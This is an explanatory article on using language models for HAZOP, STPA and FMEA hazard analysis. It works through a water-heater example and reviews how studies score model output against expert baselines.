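# How well language models perform HAZOP, STPA and FMEA

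## What do HAZOP, STPA and FMEA ask for, and how is a language model given the task?

Hazard analysis is the search for ways a system could cause harm, ideally before anyone builds it. HAZOP (hazard and operability study), STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) and FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis) are three structured methods of hazard analysis. Each gives analysts a fixed set of questions and a fixed form for the answers, so the search depends less on what they happen to think of.

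All three methods still take experts a lot of time. *Automation for HAZOP study* (Elhosary and Moselhi, 2024), a review of attempts to automate the method, describes the conventional study as slow, expensive and heavily reliant on human judgement. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) reports similar problems with STPA, because modern systems are complex and the analysts' opinions can make the results inconsistent or biased. Since 2023, researchers have tried using large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to do some or all of the work.

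A domestic water heater can show what each method requires. Cold water enters a tank through an inflow valve, a heating element warms it, and hot water leaves at the top. A thermometer in the tank sends the temperature to a controller, which opens and closes the valve and switches the element on and off to hold the water at 60 °C. Water that leaves the tank above 90 °C counts as dangerous. Diemert and Weber (2023) set this limit in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, where they tried ChatGPT on a similar heater.

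### HAZOP

Engineers at Imperial Chemical Industries in Britain developed an early version of HAZOP in the mid-1960s, and the method was first published in 1974. A team uses it to look for ways a plant could depart from what its designer intended. They divide the plant into sections, called nodes, state what each node should do, and apply short guide words to each of its properties, such as flow, pressure or temperature. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), lists seven basic guide words: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse and other than.

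"More" applied to temperature gives the deviation "more temperature". The team then asks what could cause it, what would follow, and which safeguard would prevent or limit the harm. One completed row for the heater might read:

| Node | Guide word | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | More | More temperature: water hotter than 60 °C | Thermometer reads too low, so the controller leaves the element on | Water above 90 °C reaches the tap and scalds the user | None in the design. Proposed: a cut-out that disconnects the element at 80 °C, independently of the controller |

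Pairing each guide word with each property gives a grid that anyone can write out. Some combinations, such as "reverse temperature", are meaningless. "Reverse flow" is worth examining because hot water could run back through the open inflow valve into the cold supply. The study leader usually picks the sensible combinations in advance.

The rest needs people who know the plant. IEC's HAZOP standard calls for specialists from several disciplines, under a trained and experienced leader and preferably with a recorder, and it relies on their "intuition and good judgement". The choice of which properties to examine is also partly subjective. The team's main input is a set of drawings, typically piping and instrumentation diagrams, which show the equipment, pipes, valves and instruments and how they connect. If the drawings are wrong or incomplete, the study will be too. Elhosary and Moselhi add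 two limits that better drawings would not fix: HAZOP looks at single events rather than combinations of them, and a team can overlook a hazard that no guide word points to.

### STPA

In STPA, the analysts first decide what must not happen, and then ask how the control of the system could let it happen. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the work into four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify the unsafe control actions, and explain them with loss scenarios.

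A loss occurs when stakeholders lose something they value and are not willing to give up, such as a life, a vehicle or a mission. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. The control structure is a diagram with controllers at the top and the physical process at the bottom, with commands running down and feedback running up. In the heater, the controller sends "heat on" to the element and "open" or "close" to the valve, and receives the temperature reading from the thermometer.

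The analysts then take every command and ask four questions about it. Could harm follow if the controller does not give the command? If it does give it? If it gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order? If the command stops too soon or lasts too long? Leveson and Thomas hold that these four types are provably complete, though one type can produce several unsafe control actions or none. A chain for the heater runs as follows:

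| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | L-1: Injury to a person |
| Hazard | H-1: The heater delivers water above 90 °C [L-1] |
| Control action | "Heat on", from the controller to the element |
| Unsafe control action | The controller provides "heat on" while the water at the outlet is already above 60 °C [H-1] |
| Loss scenario | Someone draws hot water and the controller opens the inflow valve. Cold water streams past the thermometer, which sits beside the inlet and correctly reports 35 °C. The controller keeps the element on, and the water at the top of the tank passes 90 °C |

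Nothing breaks in this scenario, since the thermometer measures what is in front of it and the controller follows its program. STPA exists largely to catch accidents of this kind. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) works through a real example, the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The unsafe control action was a command to disable the thrusters while the lander was still in the air. In the scenario that led to it, the landing legs vibrated within their design limits as they unfolded, and the footpad sensors sent a momentary touchdown signal to the computer. The software then shut down the descent engines, as its specification required, about 40 metres above the surface.

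STPA has strict wording rules, which matter when a model writes the entries. An unsafe control action must include the actual system state in which the command is dangerous. "The controller provides 'heat on' when it wrongly registers the water as cold" breaks this rule because the wrong reading is a cause, which belongs in the loss scenario.

STPA can begin before a detailed design exists. It needs at least one controller, one control action and one controlled process. System and safety engineers normally do the analysis, while the stakeholders choose the losses. As with HAZOP, part of the work is filling out a grid that anyone can write, in this case control actions against the four types of unsafe control action. Analysts need judgement to identify the contexts that make a command unsafe, and most of all to develop the loss scenarios. Thomas quotes a comment that the step for unsafe control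 actions works well but "the scenario process feels ad-hoc". His simplest remedy is to ask the people who know the system why a controller would behave unsafely. On one real project, this took them under 15 minutes.

Leveson and Thomas also report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causal scenarios the others found, and many more. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they teach the method and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for the comparisons.

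### FMEA

In an FMEA, a team goes through a system part by part, or a process step by step. For each one, the team writes down its function, the ways it might fail (the failure modes), the causes of each failure, and the effects nearby and on the whole system. The US armed forces formalised the method in 1949, and it later spread to aerospace, carmaking and healthcare. IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018) covers hardware, software and human actions.

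The team can then rank the failure modes. The traditional way is to give each one three ratings from 1 to 10 and multiply them:

risk priority number (RPN) = severity × occurrence × detection

In the tables that AIAG and VDA (2019), the American and German car industry bodies, publish for this purpose, 10 is the bad end of every scale. A 10 for detection therefore means that the team has almost no chance of catching the problem. Suppose that a team rates a faulty thermometer at 9 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 7 for detection:

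| Part | Function | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | Report the water temperature to the controller | Reads too low | Element stays on and water above 90 °C scalds the user | Limescale on the probe | 9 | 3 | 7 | 9 × 3 × 7 = 189 |

If the heating element tends to burn out, the team might rate this 3, 7 and 9. The product is again 189, although the worst outcome is a cold shower. In a starker example from Quality Digest (2020), one failure is rated 10, 8 and 3 and another 3, 8 and 10. Both products are 240, but only the first failure can kill the customer. The older car industry manual therefore required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. The current manual replaces the RPN with an "action priority", as VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023) explains. The team reads this priority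 from a table that gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. The IEC standard still describes the RPN, alongside a matrix method, so a study that asks a model for RPNs is testing a recognised practice, though carmakers' guidance has dropped it.

An FMEA starts from a breakdown of the system into parts or steps with their functions, and preferably a record of how similar parts have failed before. A team from several departments does the work, and under the car industry handbook, management, customers and suppliers also take part. Nearly everything except multiplying the scores depends on judgement. Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025), in *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*, note that teams often find failure modes by brainstorming, which introduces the participants' biases, and that the entries become speculative when a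 new technology has no failure history.

### Three meanings of "hazard"

The three methods are used to find different things. IEC's HAZOP standard defines a hazard as a "source of potential harm", which is broad enough to include the tank of hot water itself. In STPA, a hazard is a dangerous state of the whole system. FMEA's basic entry is the failure mode, not the hazard.

So "thermometer reads too low" is a correct failure mode in FMEA and a reasonable cause in a HAZOP row, but it is a wrong hazard in STPA. Leveson and Thomas list "brake failure" and "hydraulic leak" among the common mistakes in identifying hazards because both describe a fault inside one component. An analyst who starts with such a fault tends to overlook less obvious ways of reaching the same dangerous state.

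The burnt-out element belongs in an FMEA but not in the STPA above, because it leads to no injury. The badly placed thermometer never fails, so an FMEA that covers only how each part can break has no obvious row for it. Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, make the same distinction by drawing unreliable behaviour and unsafe behaviour as circles that only partly overlap.

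A model that lists "thermometer reads too low" as an STPA hazard has therefore identified a real danger but misapplied the method. This may lower its precision (the share of its entries that reviewers judge correct), depending on whether the reviewers were checking that the danger is real or that the method was followed.

### Handing the work to a model

A language model has not seen the plant, so whoever sets the task must describe the system in a form the model can read. Diemert and Weber wrote a description in four parts: the elements of the system ("Consider a system consisting of a Controller, Heater, Water Tank, and Thermometer"), what each element sends to or does to another, assumptions such as the temperature range of the incoming water, and the hazard. They called the hazard a "dangerous event" because the model might have learned other definitions of "hazard" in training. They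 also added a sentence saying that there were no other dangerous events. In trials without that sentence, ChatGPT raised further dangers, such as the water in the tank freezing, instead of giving only causes of the stated event.

Drawings are the other natural input, at least for HAZOP. However, Elhosary and Moselhi point out that piping and instrumentation diagrams are not to scale and do not show where components physically sit. STPA control structures do not normally show this either. The scenario with the thermometer beside the inlet depends on the thermometer's location. An expert who has seen the tank may know that location, but a model working from the diagram can only raise it as a possibility.

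The request follows the description and covers either one step of the method or the whole analysis. The model may answer with a worksheet like the ones above, a list, or a few sentences of prose. There are broadly three ways to organise the exchange.

With **a single request**, the prompt contains the description and an instruction such as "carry out an STPA of this heater", and the model returns everything from losses to loss scenarios in one answer. This arrangement takes the least effort but is the most vulnerable to early mistakes. If the model leaves the inflow valve out of its control structure, it will probably also miss every unsafe control action for that valve, and nobody has a chance to notice the omission before the analysis is finished.

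In **a sequence of requests**, a person or a program splits the method into steps and asks the model for each one separately. Diemert and Weber combined each control action with each of six guide phrases and put the resulting questions to ChatGPT one at a time. One question was whether sending the enable signal to the heater too early could heat the outflow above 90 °C. Their simplest heater had one control action, so it needed six questions. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents open-source software in which language models complete separate STPA tasks inside a larger workflow.

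Software can also do all of the clerical work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents a tool in which the user writes a short structured description with the candidate control actions and runs one command. An ordinary program then creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action, and the language model fills the slots in a structured series of small tasks. The model cannot skip a combination, but its answers can still be poor. Optional starter packs for cars, medical devices, aircraft and industrial systems supply common losses, hazards and controllers, to discourage the model from inventing its own. The experiments with this tool used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its smaller "mini" version, and two Claude models from Anthropic, Sonnet 4 and the much newer Opus 4.8.

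In a **dialogue**, an expert reads each answer and corrects it or asks a follow-up question before moving on. Diemert and Weber propose this method, which they call "co-hazard analysis". The expert writes the final results, and even a wrong answer can help if it exposes an assumption that the description left unstated. In their experiment, however, they recorded ChatGPT's first response to each question and never asked it to try again, so their results come from a sequence of requests without correction.

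A table produced through dialogue is the joint work of the expert and the model. A good table does not show how much of it the model could have produced alone, unless the researchers keep the model's answers from before the expert changed them.

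## How are model-written hazard analyses scored against expert work?

Most tests of language models on hazard analysis compare the model's output with an expert baseline, which is a human analysis of the same system. Researchers make the comparison in five main ways:

| Method | What the scorers do | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching against an expert list | Pair each model entry with an expert entry that means the same thing | Whether the unmatched entries are wrong or new |
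| Expert judgement of each item | Read every model entry and accept or reject it | What the model left out |
| Ratings by survey | Ask engineers to rate the whole analysis, for example from 1 to 5 for completeness | Which entries are wrong |
| Coding of the text | Sort passages into categories such as "correct and useful" or "incorrect" | Whether other coders would sort them the same way |
| Text similarity scores | Run a program that measures how closely two texts agree in wording or meaning | Whether any of the scenarios is true |

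### Precision and recall

Matching produces two standard figures, recall and precision. Recall is the share of hazards in the expert baseline that the model also listed, and precision is the share of the model's entries that reviewers judge correct. A model can usually raise its recall by listing more hazards, but its precision then tends to fall.

Suppose experts list 40 valid hazards for a plant and a model lists 60. Reviewers find that 24 of the model's entries match an expert entry and that 16 are new and valid. They reject the other 20.

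- Recall = 24 / 40 = 60%
- Precision, if only matches count = 24 / 60 = 40%
- Precision, if new valid hazards also count = (24 + 16) / 60 = 67%

The difference between 40% and 67% comes entirely from the 16 hazards that the experts missed. Researchers who only compare the model's list with the experts' list count these hazards as errors, although they may be the most useful entries the model produced.

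Recall has a related problem, because it treats the expert list as the full set of hazards. The experts found 40 valid hazards and the model found 16 new ones, making 56 in total. Including those it shared with the experts, the model also found 40, so each found 71% of the combined set, though someone still has to read and discard the model's 20 bad entries. All of these figures also give every hazard the same weight, so missing an explosion lowers recall no more than missing a small leak.

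### What counts as a match

Now suppose stricter reviewers accept only 16 of the 24 matches. They agree the other eight entries are valid but class them as new because the details differ from the experts' versions.

| Measure | 24 matches | 16 matches |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | 40% |
| Precision, matches only | 40% | 27% |
| Precision, with new valid hazards | 67% | 67% |
| New valid hazards | 16 | 24 |
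| Share of all known valid hazards found by each side | 71% | 63% |

With the same two lists, the stricter matching rule makes the model look worse at reproducing expert work and better at finding hazards the experts missed. A count of new hazards is therefore of little use unless the matching rule is reported with it.

Automatic matching can shift the results even more. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* compares STPAs written by different models. It originally matched entries only if their identifiers were identical, so it reported 100% disagreement when two models had merely given the same controllers different names. The replacement rule ignores very common words, divides the number of words that two entries share by the number of distinct words across both, and accepts a match above 0.4. The developers also tried a program that compares meanings. Its match rates were 43 to 61 percentage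 points higher on the same kinds of entry, and the developers treat these rates as an upper bound.

Duplicates also affect precision. If the model in the example had worded six of its 24 matches twice, its list would have 66 entries and recall would stay at 60%. Precision on matches would be 30 / 66, or 45%, if reviewers accepted both wordings, and 24 / 66, or 36%, if they counted the repeats as errors. Accepting both wordings means that repetition raises precision. Reviewers can avoid this by merging duplicates before they count.

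Models and experts may also describe hazards at different levels of detail. For the water heater, a model might list limescale on the thermometer, a loose wire and a bad calibration as three entries where an expert wrote "thermometer reads too low". A vague entry such as "temperature control fails" could match half a dozen expert entries. The length of a list is therefore a poor guide to its quality. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Claude Sonnet 4 produced an average of 183 unsafe control actions per system and GPT-4o produced 45, using the same software on the same three systems, but these counts do not show how many entries were correct.

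An entry that is right but leaves out context is also hard to score. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on hazard analysis and risk assessment, a related method from the car industry. In one case, the expert entry describes a car that unexpectedly produces drive force on a downhill urban road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model's entry describes a car that accelerates on a straight urban road and hits the vehicle in front. Wu and colleagues count this as an omission because the slope and the distance affect whether the driver can prevent the crash. However, the scenario they print with the example gives the distance but not the slope, so the model may have lost some credit for leaving out a fact it was never given.

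### Estimating what both sides missed

The overlap between two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards neither side found. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They tag the fish in one catch, release them, and check what share of a second catch is tagged.

In the example, the experts "tagged" 40 hazards and the model caught 24 of them, or 60%. If the model is equally good at finding the hazards that the experts missed, then its 40 valid hazards are 60% of everything there is to find:

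estimated total = 40 × 40 / 24 ≈ 67

The two sides found 56, so about 11 hazards would remain.

The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that the model is no more likely to find a hazard the experts found than one they missed. This is unlikely, because some hazards are obvious to everyone and models learn from the same kinds of textbooks and accident reports as engineers do. Both sides may also work from the same drawing. If the drawing leaves out a bypass pipe, neither side will list that pipe's hazards, and the formula will still give 67. Such shared omissions make the estimate too low. Missed matches make it too high. With the stricter reviewers' 16 matches, the same two lists give an estimate of 100.

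These scores cannot prove that a list is complete, because they are all calculated from hazards that somebody has already found. If the model and the experts listed the same 40 hazards, recall and precision would both be 100% and the capture-recapture estimate would be 40, even if both had missed other hazards. A program can ensure that an STPA covers every box in its grid, but it cannot check from the control structure alone whether the diagram includes every controller in the real system.

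### Expert and automated judges

Reviewers have to judge the model's entries one by one to tell valid new hazards from bad ones, so the result depends on what they accept. A generous reviewer might accept "A fire could damage the plant", which is true of nearly every plant. Reviewers can also code answers into finer categories than accept or reject, since an answer can be correct but useless. They can code whole answers, sentences or, as in Diemert and Weber's ChatGPT experiment, single words.

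Reviewers may also be harder or easier on an entry if they know a machine wrote it. In a blinded review, the organiser mixes the two lists, puts all the entries into one format and hides where each came from, though the model's style may still reveal which entries it wrote. Blinding also subjects the experts' entries to the same scrutiny, whereas the worked example assumed that all 40 were valid.

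A study should also have at least two reviewers and report how well they agree. In *SAFARI*, two engineers independently checked each of 3,000 cases and agreed on about 90% of the annotations before a senior engineer settled the rest. Raw percentages like this can be misleading, because two people who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

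A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two reviewers each accept 90 of 100 entries. They both accept the same 85 and reject the same five, so they agree on 90%. If each had accepted 90% at random, they would have agreed on about 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each had accepted only 50 entries, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. The risk categories in *SAFARI* are unevenly distributed, so chance probably accounts for part of its 90% agreement.

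Some researchers use a language model as the judge. Wu and colleagues did this because a correct hazard description can take many forms, so they could not score answers by comparing the wording. Their judge, Qwen3.6-Max, received the scenario, the expert's answer and the tested model's answer, and gave a score from 1 to 5 against written criteria. On a sample of 180 outputs, its scores correlated strongly with those of certified safety engineers, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.95 depending on the criterion.

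They also checked whether the judge favoured models from its own family by having both Qwen3.6-Max and GPT-5.5 score the outputs of two other Qwen models. The two judges' correlations with the engineers' ratings differed by at most 0.027. This small difference doesn't rule out favouritism, because correlation depends on the order and spacing of the scores. A judge that added half a point to every Qwen answer would correlate with the engineers just as well.

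Averaging scores across criteria can also hide a weakness, whether the raters are people or models, and a survey that asks engineers for one overall rating could easily do the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.598 for its hazard descriptions in *SAFARI*. It scored 0.971 for naming the people at risk, 0.626 for the physical consequences and 0.197 for the chain of events leading to the hazard. None of the nine models scored above 0.200 on that last criterion.

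### Text similarity scores

Text similarity scores need no reviewer because a program measures how much the model's text has in common with a reference text, usually written by an expert. BLEU, designed for machine translation, calculates the share of the model's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference. It combines the four shares into one score and lowers the score if the model's text is too short. ROUGE-L, designed for summaries, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

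Take this reference sentence about the water heater: "the controller sends heat on while the outlet water is above 60 degrees". Here are two invented candidates, with both scores out of 100:

| Candidate | Is it a hazard? | Words shared | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the controller sends heat on while the outlet water is below 60 degrees" | No, this is normal operation | 12 of 13 | 79 | 92 |
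| "heating continues although water leaving the tank is already too hot" | Yes | 3 of 11 | 0 | 17 |

The false candidate differs from the reference by one word. It matches the reference on 12 of 13 single words, 10 of 12 word pairs, 8 of 11 triples and 7 of 10 four-word sequences, and BLEU takes the geometric mean of those fractions. The true candidate shares no word pair with the reference, so its BLEU score is zero.

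Cosine similarity can avoid the second mistake. In one common version, a language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, which is treated as a direction in space, and the score is based on the angle between the two directions. Texts with related meanings point in similar directions, and identical directions score 1. The true candidate should do much better on this measure, but the false one would probably still score highly, since it concerns the same controller, water and temperature.

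Alenjareghi, Keivanpour and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-driven FMEA for safe human-robot collaboration in disassembly*, used all three measures. Their system retrieves passages from an FMEA database and uses them to write risk analyses for work in which people and robots take products apart together. Compared with reference documents from ISO, the international standards body, its output scored 86.5 on BLEU, 89.2 on ROUGE-L and 0.92 on cosine similarity. These scores mean that the output closely resembles the wording of the reference documents. The paper presents them as evidence of precision, but they do not measure precision as defined above, because they don't indicate what share of the listed failures could really happen in a given workplace. They also don't measure how many failures the system missed.

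The clearest test of what similarity scores miss comes from the wider field of systems engineering. In *Trust at Your Own Peril*, Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude to write 52 short passages of planning documents for an unmanned military vehicle, which an expert team had already written for a US defence training course. They scored the results with MAUVE, which compares two collections of texts as wholes. It groups similar texts, counts how many from each collection fall into each group, and converts the difference between the two sets of counts into a score from 0 to 1.

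Every model scored close to zero with the first two versions of the prompts. The third version, which mainly added a length limit such as "no more than four sentences", raised the scores to 0.91 for GPT-4, 0.97 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.99 for Claude. Much of the apparent gap between the models and the experts had come from the length of the answers.

Topcu and colleagues then examined the best-scoring set, Claude's, by hand. Two coders who knew they were reading AI output worked independently, and a third analyst combined their findings. The set had a MAUVE score of 0.99 and used the format and vocabulary of an expert, but the coders found requirements that came too early in the design process, details that nobody had asked for, and numbers with no basis. The experts had set a maximum cost of $0.6 million per vehicle, while Claude wrote $383 million. In another passage, Claude limited the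 cost of buying and running the whole fleet to $25 million, about a fifteenth of its own figure for one vehicle.

These models are now old, and newer ones may well avoid such errors, but the measure is weak regardless of the model's age. HAZOP worksheets can show the same pattern. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) found that only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid, even though the text resembled expert work.

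### How reliable is the expert baseline?

An expert baseline is one team's answer, and another team might give a different one. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) compared two teams' results from the same FMEA. The teams came from two large teaching hospitals in one English NHS trust and included staff from several professions. In 2009, each team separately analysed how its hospital prescribed, gave and monitored the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin.

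Westgard's *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (2012) summarizes a comparison of two teams that each listed about 50 failure modes. Only 17 appeared on both lists, and the teams did not agree on the five most important failures. One team's risk priority numbers added up to 1,165 and the other's to 4,518.

If the first team's list were the expert baseline, the second team's recall would be 17 / 50, or 34%. A model that scored 34% against either list would do about as well as a team of hospital staff. Capture-recapture estimates that there are 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147, failure modes in total. The two teams together found about 83.

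Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the hospitals. *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* compared two institutions' ratings of a radiotherapy technique and often linked the differences to how each one worked.

Shebl and colleagues then checked the teams' results against outside evidence. They sent the lists to 56 staff who had been invited to join the teams but had not taken part. Only three replied, all senior doctors, and one of them pointed out failures that the lists had left out, including not checking for allergies and not recording the patient's weight and age. The researchers also searched three years of the trust's incident reports and found 22 relevant cases. The teams had listed the types of failure in 13 of them (59%). Of the other nine, seven were missed doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route of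 administration.

Neither team had listed missed doses, the most commonly reported problem. Capture-recapture cannot detect this kind of shared omission. However, the 59% is not a reliable measure of the teams' true recall, because hospital staff report only a small part of what goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which reporting systems recorded about 6% of the adverse events that reviewers found in patients' records.

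Expert risk ratings vary as well. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British lung radiotherapy centre individually rated 34 failure modes. For 17 of them, the ratings for severity, occurrence or detectability differed by more than five points. The group then met to agree on final scores, removing two failure modes and adding four. A model's rating that is three points from the agreed score may be no further from it than some of the experts' individual ratings were.

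One remedy is to have two expert teams analyse the same system, then compare the model's recall of one team's findings with the other team's recall of those findings. The main obstacle is the staff time this takes. Westgard quotes an estimate by Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?*, that a typical healthcare FMEA takes eight people eight 90-minute meetings, or 96 staff hours.

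### Variation between repeated runs

A model can also produce a different analysis each time it is given the same prompt, because it normally picks its words partly at random. Researchers can reduce this variation by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model choose the most likely next word, and by fixing the "seed", the number that starts the random process. Neither setting guarantees identical output from a commercial service.

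*Who Analyses the Analyser?* repeated its analyses of an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller, using four models and three seeds. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and system, the standard deviation of the number of unsafe control actions was at most 12% of the mean.

Repeated runs can produce similar numbers of unsafe control actions yet differ in content. In another experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini analysed the safety tool itself three times under each of five sets of instructions, and a program checked which of 29 safety principles appeared in the text. Under the fullest instructions, the number of unsafe control actions varied by only 2.4%, the least of the five, but the runs also agreed least on which principles appeared, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.54. The developers also report that a striking improvement in an earlier exploratory run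 disappeared when they repeated the test with fixed settings.

"From hallucinations to hazards", a 2026 paper in *Safety Science*, apparently found that quality can also change between runs. According to *AI in HAZOP*, a blog post by the process safety company SynergenOG, the paper's pilot study ran safety-critical scenarios three times, and the share of successful responses could stay stable while hazard identification scores shifted and causal reasoning remained poor. The post gives no figures for the size of the shifts.

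When a study includes several runs, the score depends on how researchers combine them. Pooling the lists can only raise recall or leave it unchanged, but it gives reviewers more bad entries to reject. Reporting the best run overstates what an engineer should expect from a single attempt. An average over all the runs, reported with the range, comes closer to what that engineer would see.

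## Can models find unsafe control actions in a system that people have already modelled?

Finding unsafe control actions seems to be the STPA step best suited to a language model. Engineers have already defined the losses and hazards and drawn the control structure, so the analyst now has to check each control action against four ways it could be unsafe. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that even a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios.

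Three studies tested models mainly on this step. Diemert and Weber drew the control structure of a water heater for their experiment, while the other two teams used systems that experts had already analysed. Thomas (2024), in *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, set the harder task of analysing a satellite from the beginning. The three studies differ in how much help they gave the model:

| Study | Model | What people supplied | What the model had to produce |
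|---|---|---|---|
| Diemert and Weber | ChatGPT, version of 9 January 2023 | The control structure in words, one dangerous event and every candidate unsafe control action | A yes or no, with reasons |
| *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* | ChatGPT in 2023 | Anything from the system's name to a full control structure | Lists of unsafe control actions |
| Raeisdanaei and colleagues | GPT-4o | Losses, hazards, worked examples and a picture of the control structure | 50 unsafe control actions, 50 loss scenarios, and links between hazards and losses |

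All of these models are now old, so the 2023 results are mainly of historical interest. The second study, by Yi Qi and colleagues, is easy to misdate because it appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in a journal in March 2025. It is also unclear which model the study used. Qi and colleagues name GPT-3.5 as the model behind ChatGPT in the first version of the preprint, but Raeisdanaei and colleagues describe the same work as using GPT-4. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to AI safety tools themselves and found a similar hazard, in which two results are silently attributed to different model versions.

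### Yes-or-no questions about a water heater

Diemert and Weber drew three versions of their heater. The simplest has no valves. The larger versions add valves on the water flowing in and out, and a second feedback loop inside the plant, such as a heat exchanger. They chose a heater partly because words like "tank" and "valve" are common in training data, so the test was fairly easy.

Each of the 78 questions already contained a candidate unsafe control action. ChatGPT only had to judge whether that action could make the water too hot, and explain why.

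Diemert and Weber, who are both experienced with STPA, then sorted every word of the answers into one of three codes:

- **Correct and useful:** the text correctly judges whether the command could lead to the dangerous event, or gives a credible reason.
- **Correct but not useful:** the text is true but doesn't help with the question, for example because it repeats the system description.
- **Incorrect:** the text is false, draws an invalid inference or could mislead an analyst.

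The two coders worked separately, usually coding whole sentences, then met to discuss their codes and could change them. Where they still disagreed, "useful" and "incorrect" each overrode "not useful". The results exclude the roughly 150 words, out of some 9,400, that one coder called useful and the other called incorrect.

| Version of the heater | Questions | Answers with something correct and useful | Answers with something incorrect | Words correct and useful | Words incorrect |
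|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 6 | 5 | 3 | 49% | 11% |
| Middle | 28 | 20 | 14 | 44% | 17% |
| Most complex | 44 | 25 | 29 | 28% | 36% |
| All | 78 | 50 (64%) | 46 (59%) | 35% | 27% |

The 64% figure is generous because an answer counted if it contained a single useful passage. More than half of the answers also contained something wrong. True but unhelpful text made up 38% of the words, including general advice to monitor the temperature and install safety mechanisms.

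Diemert and Weber do not report how often ChatGPT's yes-or-no verdicts were right, which an engineer would probably want to know first. They counted a correct verdict as useful, so the 28 answers with no useful words (36% of all answers) presumably gave the wrong verdict.

In one case, ChatGPT reached the right verdict for a wrong reason. Asked whether opening the inflow valve too early could push the outgoing water above 90 °C, it correctly answered no, but added that the valve "does not affect the temperature of the water flowing out". This is false, because the incoming water is normally cooler than the water in the tank. An engineer who accepted that reason could also dismiss the opposite case, in which the valve stays shut, no cold water arrives and the element keeps heating.

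The two reviewers felt that even incorrect explanations could help them, because reading one made them think harder about the system and sometimes led them to an insight that ChatGPT had not mentioned. They did not measure this effect.

The researchers report a kappa of 0.89, which would normally indicate strong agreement beyond chance. However, they calculated it after discussing and revising their codes, so it shows that two colleagues could resolve their differences but is little evidence that two independent coders would have coded the answers the same way. The study also has no recall figure, because there was no expert list to compare with and the questions already contained every candidate unsafe control action.

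The study's most striking result is the increase in incorrect words from 11% to 17% to 36%, and Diemert and Weber report that each increase is statistically significant. Their tests treat each word as an independent observation, but words in the same answer are not independent, because one mistaken idea can make a whole sentence incorrect. The answers averaged about 120 words.

Comparing whole answers is fairer. ChatGPT wrote an average of 15.5 incorrect words per answer about the simplest heater, 19.8 about the middle one and 41.5 about the most complex. The first increase could easily be luck, because there were only six answers about the simplest heater. The second is harder to attribute to luck. A standard t-test on the published averages suggests that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, although this result would still miss the strict threshold that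 Diemert and Weber set for their own tests.

### How much should the experts do?

Qi and colleagues used published analyses of two systems as their expert baselines. The first system is an automatic emergency brake, which stops a car when a collision is close and the driver has not reacted in time. The published analysis lists four unsafe control actions for the brake command:

1. The system does not command the brakes, and this causes a hazard.
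2. It commands the brakes when there is no risk of collision.
3. It commands the brakes too late.
4. It brakes for too long or too short a time.

The second system manages electricity demand by controlling when household appliances run, so that the load stays within the network's capacity.

The team tried three ways of dividing the work between ChatGPT and human experts. "One-off simplex" collaboration is a single request that names only the system and the method. "Recurring simplex" is a sequence of requests, one for each STPA step, with no review between steps. "Recurring duplex" is a dialogue in which the experts rework each answer before asking the next question.

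For the emergency brake, the paper's appendix makes it possible to separate ChatGPT's answers from the experts' additions:

| Scheme | Baseline entries in ChatGPT's own answer | Missing from that answer |
|---|---|---|
| One-off simplex | 2 of 4 | Braking without a collision risk; braking too long or too short |
| Recurring simplex | 3 of 4 | No brake command |
| Recurring duplex | 3 of 4, and the experts added the fourth | No brake command |

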